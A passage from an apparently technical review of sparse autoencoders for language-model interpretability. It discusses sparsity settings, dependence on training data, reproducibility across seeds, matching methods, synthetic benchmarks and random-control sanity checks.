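Setting L0 too low causes similar mixing even when the dictionary has room for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created artificial activations from 50 features at right angles, with an average of 11 present at a time. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with three values of L0:

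| L0 | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent was affected by mixing |
| 11 | The 50 true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, alongside others that mixed features |

At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 because it could use only five of the eleven features usually present. A mixed latent can cover part of several features at once. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens whenever L0 is below its true value. Researchers often compare designs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lower error, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

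Starting training with L0 too low also causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. When the researchers raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas the autoencoder learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average overlap between decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of 11. They also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents worked best near the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they infer that most are too sparse.

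This inference is plausible but far from certain. In one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend using the measure mainly to rule out L0 values that are too low. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

The best L0 values were lower in the spelling experiments. Single latents identified first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers, and about 50 to 100 in the second half. They identified rare letters such as Z best at the lowest values. The two sets of results come from different autoencoders and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that one L0 is right for every feature in a model.

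### Changing the training text

Two dictionaries with identical settings can differ if their training text differs. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small conversational model. Each had 32,768 latents. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, and the other on 400 million tokens from a collection of chats.

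| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% (L0 of 57) | 74.2% (L0 of 71) |
| The Pile | 75.4% (L0 of 75) | 80.8% (L0 of 63) |

Each dictionary reconstructed unfamiliar text less accurately, even though it used more active latents. L0 therefore depends partly on the text used for the test.

The gap between the dictionaries was much larger for one direction, the average difference between Qwen's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from a few latents in each dictionary. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. They suspect that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of this size to have a latent for them, which would fit the link between frequency and dictionary size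 in Claude 3 Sonnet. But they describe the results as preliminary, and they trained only one dictionary on each text, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

A forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, compares the effect of training text with those of other settings. It reports the share of latents in one dictionary whose decoder directions closely match a direction in another:

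| What differs between the two dictionaries | Share of latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Training text | 6–29% |
| Number of active latents (*k* of 16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Activation rule | 43–60% |
| Seed | 55–83% |
| Dictionary size (3,072 or 12,288 latents) | 78–89% of the smaller dictionary, 22–26% of the larger |

Changing the training text had the largest effect, apart from the extra latents that a larger dictionary necessarily has. The figure was lowest between TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and RedPajama, a broad collection of mostly web text, and highest between RedPajama and the Pile, which is similarly broad. Differences in subject matter probably explain much of the range.

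The figures for seeds may not apply to larger dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared across seeds.

Even two broad collections of text can give different dictionaries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama with dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens from OpenWebText, all for Pythia-70m, a small research model. It reports similarities and differences, and concludes that autoencoders depend heavily on their training text. A researcher could train on many kinds of text and pool the latents, but would then have to decide which ones were duplicates.

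### Nested dictionaries and sizes chosen for a task

Matryoshka training is the main attempt to prevent absorption by changing the autoencoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso object that it makes hedging worse, because each early group of latents has to reconstruct activations by itself and so acts like a narrow dictionary.

One proposal is to use hedging and absorption to offset each other. Hedging adds part of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it. Researchers can make the two roughly cancel by adjusting how much the inner groups count in the loss. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner group a quarter of the weight of the full dictionary produced an almost perfect result.

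They also tried this on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested groups of 128 to 32,768 latents. Giving each group about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one beat both equal weights and ordinary training on several tests, including classification with a few latents. On one test, higher weights on the inner groups worked better, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They show that a single weight can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature. Researchers still have to choose the group sizes, so the method doesn't determine how many latents there should be.

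Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. For example, a single base64 latent is convenient for finding base64 text, while three are more useful for studying how a model handles the digits in it. When they used single latents to classify text, such as by language or review sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets.

This approach doesn't require a true number of features, but it gives no rule for finding the right size in advance, so researchers have to train several dictionaries and compare them. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary size or L0 reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it, so even a well-chosen dictionary can have a latent for words starting with S that misses "short".

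## Experiments that repeat the training

Researchers can train two autoencoders with the same model, text and settings, changing only the seed, which fixes the random weights each starts from. If the latents were the model's own features, both runs should produce the same list in a different order. Researchers test this by measuring the share of latents in one autoencoder that have a counterpart in the other. Published shares range from about 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

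### Matching two dictionaries

Latent 500 in one run has no special connection with latent 500 in another, so the latents have to be paired up first. Researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, and accept a pair if its cosine is at least 0.7. They choose the pairs in one of three ways:

- Under best match, each latent in the first dictionary takes the most similar latent in the second, even if another latent has already taken it.
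- Under mutual nearest neighbours, two latents form a pair only if each is the other's best match.
- Under one-to-one matching, every latent gets a partner of its own. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
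| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Under best match, A1 and A2 both match B1, so two of the three latents in A have a match. Under mutual nearest neighbours, only A1 has a match, because B1 is closer to A1 than to A2. The Hungarian algorithm also gives two matches, but it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. A3 has no match under any rule, though it would have one with a cut-off of 0.6.

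The choice of matching rule seems to matter less in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used best match and then repeated the comparison with one-to-one matching. The two sets of matched latents were about 98 per cent the same. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference.

A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues checked this on Pythia-70m in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles within it but breaks any link to the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent reached 0.7. They also found that latents with matches in every run activated on the same tokens as their partners, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03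 for the second-best match.

Features with similar directions and activations can still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, recommends reporting how many matched pairs of features also pass a test of their effects on the output.

### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test than a single cosine. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of the latents passed. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 latents passed after training on 8 billion tokens.

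The researchers then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some latents might therefore never reappear, however many times the training is repeated.

People can describe some of the unmatched latents. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted with 86.5 per cent accuracy where it would activate. The latent assigned to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.1 and activated on something else. A single run can therefore lack a latent for a recognisable pattern that has one in another run.

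The overlap between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose when they trained for longer. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK ones. This fits the result from Leask and colleagues, whose ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had about 94 per cent of their latents in common.

Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Some of the similarity between those dictionaries may therefore come from the starting weights rather than from Gemma 2.

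### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two runs can show how many latents match but not which ones would match again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. For each latent in one run, they measured

reappearance rate = number of other runs with a match ÷ 95

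The average was about 0.75. The researchers called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. They report two slightly different splits for these settings, one with 52 per cent stable and 10 per cent unstable, the other with 45 and 8 per cent. The remaining latents, 38 or 47 per cent of the dictionary depending on the split, reappeared in some runs but not others.

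To find out how much each group contributes, the researchers removed latents from the reconstruction and measured the effect on explained variance and on GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents activated on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage on both measures. Frequency can't explain the difference, because the larger unstable group would activate about 1.6 times as often in total. Part of the explanation may be that stable latents more often activate very strongly.

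The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had the open language model Qwen3-32B describe each latent and test how well the description predicted where the latent activates. The comparison below covers descriptions that scored above 0.7.

| | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions containing "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
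| Example | Words beginning with "wr" | The phrase "no longer" and similar negations |

The language model GPT-5 could usually tell stable latents from the others by their descriptions. After seeing 100 labelled examples, it classified 88 of another 100 correctly. Stable latents were also about four and a half times as likely to have a description with a perfect score.

Unstable latents can reflect structure that is shared between runs. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Every cosine between the two sets is either ⅔ or −⅓, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so a comparison of the spaces would show perfect agreement.

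Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run accounted for the unstable latents in a second run almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. By an entropy-based measure, the unstable latents occupied about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. That is still a large region, since 59 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 450.

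Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this could happen. They generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds nearly always learned the other 80, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that unstable latents in a real model could have other causes.

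When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### Why another study found fewer than 4 per cent

*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, from March 2026, reports much lower agreement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs less compute to run. They trained three to five TopK dictionaries for each version of three models. Between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent of latents matched a latent in a dictionary trained from another seed, meaning that the two were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Pruning wasn't the main cause of the low agreement, because the figures for the unpruned Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were only 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

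| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Borobia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model and layer | GPT-2, layer 7 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 12 |
| Other models | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| Dictionary size | 16,384 in the main experiment | 9,216 to 18,432 |
| Active latents per token | 64 | 64 |
| Training text | 1 billion tokens | 1.5 million tokens |
| Variance left unexplained | 11% | 36–41% for unpruned models |
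| Matching rule | Best match | Mutual nearest neighbours |

The choice of model can't explain most of the gap. Both teams trained dictionaries of similar size for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the latents there were stable. The average reappearance rate must therefore have been at least 53 per cent. The matching rule is also unlikely to explain the gap, since switching to one-to-one matching barely changed the results for GPT-2.

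Training length is the most likely cause. Borobia and colleagues used about one six-hundredth as much text, and their 20,000 training steps for the Gemma models would have used each token at least 27 times on average. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, trained on different amounts of text, with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. Only 2.2 per cent of latents passed after 5 million tokens, but 28.9 per cent did after 50 million. This comparison is between training lengths, not seeds, but the lowest figure is in the same range as the pruning study's.

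Some of the unmatched latents in a briefly trained dictionary may still be converging on the right directions. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of latents. However, that agreement is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one pair of moderately similar latents from a ReLU autoencoder, one latent's description referred to medical words and the other's to mathematical expressions and code.

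Short training may also affect the pruning study's main result. Borobia and colleagues report that 50 to 80 per cent of latents matched between dictionaries for a model and its lightly pruned version, far more than between two seeds for the same model. They attribute the matches to features that survive pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both dictionaries started from the same random directions and training moved them only a little, many latents would match regardless of how pruning changed the model.

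The same explanation would fit another surprising result. After one kind of pruning, 76 per cent of the rarest latents in Gemma 3 had a match, compared with 15 per cent of the most common ones. Training adjusts a latent mostly when it activates, so rare latents would stay closer to their starting directions. This is a conjecture, and one could test it by training the dictionaries for the original and pruned models from different seeds and comparing them.

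Having many latents active per token can also cause very low agreement between seeds. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents for Pythia-70m on a billion tokens. With 64 latents active per token, 64 per cent of latents had a match in both of the other seeds. With 256 active, only 3.4 per cent did. Many latents in the 256-active dictionaries rarely or never activated, but only about 16 per cent of the rest had a match in both.

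### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

Changing the activation rule can remove most of the instability, but the autoencoder then explains less of the variance. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81 per cent of the latents in ReLU autoencoders with about 62 active latents per token were stable, and only 0.3 per cent were unstable. These autoencoders explained 83 per cent of the variance, while TopK autoencoders explained 89 per cent with 64 active latents. JumpReLU autoencoders were between the two in stability and explained nearly as much variance as TopK.

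Agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are correct. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries became more stable with fewer active latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that having too few causes an autoencoder to mix features. Training favours combining colour and shape into "blue square" in every run, so all the runs could learn the same misleading latent.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried adding a penalty on the size of the weights:

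new loss = reconstruction error + λ(‖*E*‖² + ‖*D*‖²)

The terms in brackets are the sums of the squared weights in the encoder and decoder. Because the decoder directions keep a fixed length during training, the penalty reduces only the encoder weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m, the penalty raised the share of live latents that three seeds had in common from less than 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

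The increase is smaller when counted in latents. With 40 latents active per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 alive, so going from 2 per cent of the original dictionary to 35 per cent of the remaining latents means going from about 330 latents to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small dictionary without the penalty for comparison.

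Their results also show how much the number of matches between seeds depends on the training recipe. Without the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of their latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a latent from another seed, but Lim and colleagues found far more matches in the same layer of the same model.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs instead of changing the loss:

1. Train several autoencoders from different seeds.
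2. Go through their latents in order, keeping each one only if its cosine with every latent already kept is below 0.7.
3. Measure how often each latent in this pool reappears across the runs.
4. Start a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappear most often, and train it on about 2 million more tokens.

The new dictionary had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. But the extra training made some stable latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help with reconstruction.

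The researchers set the size of each dictionary at 16,384 latents in advance, so pooling the runs doesn't determine how many latents a dictionary should have. The pool also grows with the number of runs. If 8 per cent of the latents in each run appear in almost no other run, each run adds about 1,300 directions, and 96 runs could add as many as 126,000.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents would reappear from measurements on a single run. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable. A method combining six measurements ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 61 per cent for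 activation frequency alone.

### The case for making consistency a priority

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure how well their dictionaries agree across training runs. If the latents change with every seed, other teams can't easily replicate a finding about one of them, and researchers have to describe the latents again after each run. Consistency matters even more when a dictionary comes from private data, because outsiders can't check its descriptions against the text.

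"Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs" proposes matching the latents from two training runs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. It reports an average of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations and takes this as evidence that high consistency is achievable. The share of latents that match still depends on how the similarities are distributed. With a cut-off of 0.7, every pair would pass if all had a similarity of 0.8, but only half would pass if half had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.6, although the average is 0.80 in both cases.

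Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Their argument rests on much the same assumptions as the uniqueness theorem from Peng and colleagues. The number of examples in their guarantee is

*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* latents from *m*)²

For 16 latents with three active, the theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 examples. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the required number has more than 360 digits. Autoencoders may need far fewer examples to agree in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree with fewer.

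In a test with 16 artificial features, a TopK autoencoder recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite order in language models, where autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable. The researchers in the artificial test knew the correct dictionary size and number of active latents and gave both to the TopK autoencoder, which nobody can do for a language model.

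Because runs disagree, Paulo and Belrose instead recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the model's features. This view is compatible with measuring consistency, since a researcher who makes a claim about a particular latent should at least check that it reappears in other runs, even if no single dictionary is correct.

### Why repeated runs don't give a total

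Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. If the catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish, and *r* fish are in both, the capture-recapture formula is

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *r*

One could treat two dictionaries as two catches from the model's features. The following figures are only an illustration of what would happen, not published estimates:

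| Share of latents found again | Latents in both dictionaries | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12,288 | 16,384² ÷ 12,288 | About 21,800 |
| 4% | About 655 | 16,384² ÷ 655 | About 410,000 |

Neither result estimates the number of features in any model, because the formula wrongly assumes that every feature has the same chance of being in a dictionary. If every latent in the GPT-2 experiment had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in each other run, nearly all of them would have reappeared in 62 to 88 per cent of the other runs. Instead, about half reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and nearly a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer.

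The formula can give a total that is far too low when some features are more likely to be found than others. Suppose a model has 12,288 features that every run finds and another 4,096,000 that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found. An average run would find all 12,288 common features and 4,096 of the rare ones, which fills a dictionary of 16,384. A second run would find about 75 per cent of them again, and the formula would give about 21,800, although the model has more than 4 million features.

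The estimate also assumes that each run finds features independently of the others. Dictionaries that differ only in their seeds share their text, training objective and often data order, so a feature that one run misses because it is rare in the text will probably be missing from the others too. This again makes the estimated number of features too low.

Missed matches instead raise the estimate. If two dictionaries had learned the same 16,384 features, but short training left only 4 per cent of the pairs with a cosine above 0.7, the formula would give 410,000 features, 25 times the number they had learned.

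The formula also requires each latent to represent exactly one feature. Splitting, absorption and mixing all violate this requirement, as do regions where each run learns different directions. In the three-dimensional example, the two dictionaries have no matching latents, so *r* is zero and the formula gives no finite answer, even though both dictionaries describe the same space.

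## Tests with known answers and random controls

Repeated runs can produce the same wrong latents, so researchers also use two other kinds of test. In one, they build artificial activations from features they choose and check how many of those features an autoencoder learns. In the other, they replace part of the autoencoder or the language model with random numbers and check whether the usual scores fall.

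### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the first experiment, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

*h* = *b*₁*s*₁*w*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂*w*₂ + … + *b*₃₂₀₀*s*₃₂₀₀*w*₃₂₀₀

Here *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *b*ᵢ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and *s*ᵢ is its strength, which is usually close to 1. On average, 20 features are present at a time.

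In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real dictionaries.

The researchers trained four designs on each version, all with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Both settings were correct, so neither could explain the failures. For each true feature, the researchers found the latent with the most similar decoder direction. The closest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about a third with a given feature. In the version with equal frequencies, only three features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.8.

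| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With realistic frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only about 220 to 290 of the 3,200 features. The dictionary size equalled the true number of features, so reporting it as the count would have given the right total even though most of the true features had no matching latent. A correct count is therefore no evidence that the latents correspond to the true features.

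The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which helps to explain why the reconstruction looked so good. With these frequencies, the most common share *q* of the features accounts for roughly this share of all appearances:

share of appearances = 1 − 10^(−4.3*q*)

The most common 8 per cent of features make up about 55 per cent of appearances, and the most common 43 per cent make up almost 99 per cent, so an autoencoder that missed the other 57 per cent of features would hardly lose any explained variance. The three weaker designs explained more than 55 per cent of the variance, so some of their reconstruction must have come from latents that matched no feature, or from matched latents that activated when their feature was absent.

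TopK's result with equal frequencies shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs missed a solution that existed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves training less room to settle on a different solution. But BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying the limit to a batch instead of to each activation, so the gap between their results, 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, suggests that small details of training can determine whether the features are recovered.

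### How hard the test was

The researchers argue that real activations would be harder still, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. They are probably right about correlation, but their test was also unusually hard because it used only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. If all strengths are 1 and each encoder row equals the true direction, 20 active features produce a typical error of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45, in every reading. About 40 absent features would then have readings above 1, the value for a present feature without interference. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the typical error from 20 active features would be only 0.09.

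Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension, up from about two in earlier tests, because researchers commonly train dictionaries with 32 or more latents per dimension. But the number of features per dimension in a language model may be very different from the number of latents per dimension in a dictionary.

Autoencoders do much better on easier data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them present at a time. An ordinary autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost perfectly if it had enough latents and the penalty was in a suitable range. The method can therefore work, but it is still unclear whether language models resemble the easy case or the hard one.

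### Larger artificial models

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make artificial data more realistic. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature can appear only when its more general parent does, and features with the same parent never appear together. The features also vary in frequency and are weakly correlated.

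They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the true number of features, because they assume that dictionaries for language models are always too small. They scored each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The most accurate design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of only about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained more information than the latents captured.

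Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the limitation lies in the autoencoders and their training, since every feature in their data is a direction. Their set-up doesn't fully separate this limitation from the effect of a small dictionary, which causes latents to mix features however good the training is. They accept that this mixing happens and regard it as the problem to solve. The test with 3,200 latents for 3,200 features supports their conclusion more directly, because the dictionary had room for every feature.

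Choosing the design with the best reconstruction would have produced one of the worst dictionaries. Matching pursuit, a slower encoding method, explained the most variance of the five designs but recovered features poorly. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well. It had apparently learned to use accidental overlaps between directions.

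Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark and measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design | Variance explained (*k* = 20) | Average best cosine (*k* = 20) | Variance explained (*k* = 100) | Average best cosine (*k* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
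| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here but first in the benchmark's original results. The two tests must have differed in more than the measure of recovery, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents couldn't average 0.83 over 16,384 features. Each latent would have to be close to four nearly perpendicular directions at once. The ranking of designs on artificial data therefore isn't settled, even on the same benchmark.

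In a smaller experiment, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) looked for the point at which autoencoders stop recovering nested features and start merging them, but found neither recovery nor merging in 200 training runs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a feature and its best latent was only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required to count as recovery. About ten times as many latents were active as there were features present. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, and the excess of active latents suggests that the sparsity penalty was too weak in those ten. Even so, the experiment shows that training may not end at the dictionary with the lowest loss, so proving which dictionary that is doesn't establish what an autoencoder will learn.

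### What counts as recovery

These percentages depend on the definition of recovery. Shi and colleagues distinguish between recovering a feature's direction and recovering its strength on each input. An autoencoder can do one without the other. In the 100-dimensional test, for example, interference would often cause a simple encoder to activate the wrong latents even if every decoder direction were correct.

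Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two kinds of feature recovery favour different L0 settings. On the data from *SynthSAEBench*, decoder directions still matched the true features well at a high L0, but the accuracy with which latents activated on the right inputs peaked at a lower L0 and then fell as L0 rose. A researcher could therefore report more or fewer recovered features for the same dictionary, depending on which kind of match they required.

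The encoder may be responsible for part of the gap. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes tests with 3,072 to 12,288 artificial features, or 4 to 16 per dimension. Solving for the feature strengths separately on each sample, with the dictionary fixed, recovered them more accurately than the encoder did. A poor match on individual inputs therefore doesn't always mean that the dictionary is wrong.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that bears directly on counting:

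uniqueness = number of different features that are some latent's best match ÷ number of latents

If four latents have features 7, 7, 12 and 30 as their best matches, the uniqueness is 0.75, because the four latents match only three different features. The measure corrects a count for duplicates but not for poor matches, since every latent has a best match, even if it is a bad one. It also works only on artificial data.

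### Autoencoders with random parts

For language models, researchers have to use controls instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. Alongside the ordinary autoencoders, they trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
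- **Nearly frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows keep their random starting values. Training adjusts the decoder and how easily each latent activates.

In the main comparison, the controls scored about as well as the ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, which measures how well written descriptions predict where latents activate, and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, which tests how well a single latent identifies a concept. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. If these scores measured whether an autoencoder had learned the model's features, the ordinary versions should have scored far higher.

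No single control achieved all of these scores. The detailed results for BatchTopK at one layer, with an L0 of 160, are more mixed:

| Test | Ordinary | Frozen decoder | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85.2% | 57.0% | 78.5% | 47.5% |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
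| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Choosing the best control for each test makes the controls look stronger than any one of them was. The headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the nearly frozen decoder, which was well behind on probing with five latents.

The scores also need to be compared with what an autoencoder can get without learning anything. Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing tasks. The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact (such as the country Paris is in) and one for leaving other facts alone (such as the language people speak there). An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One control for Llama 3 8B failed to train. It explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but it still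 scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary autoencoder. The frozen decoder's 0.55 for Gemma is therefore close to the score for making no edit.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the gaps between ordinary autoencoders and random controls were statistically significant, using two models, three layers in total and two autoencoder designs, with three training runs of each version. Ordinary autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

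Chanin repeated the standard tests five times on one unchanged autoencoder. He estimates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for probing with one latent, and by 0.016 for interpretability, before the difference is reliable. The main gap of 0.03 could therefore be noise for probing but is probably real for interpretability. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of latents.

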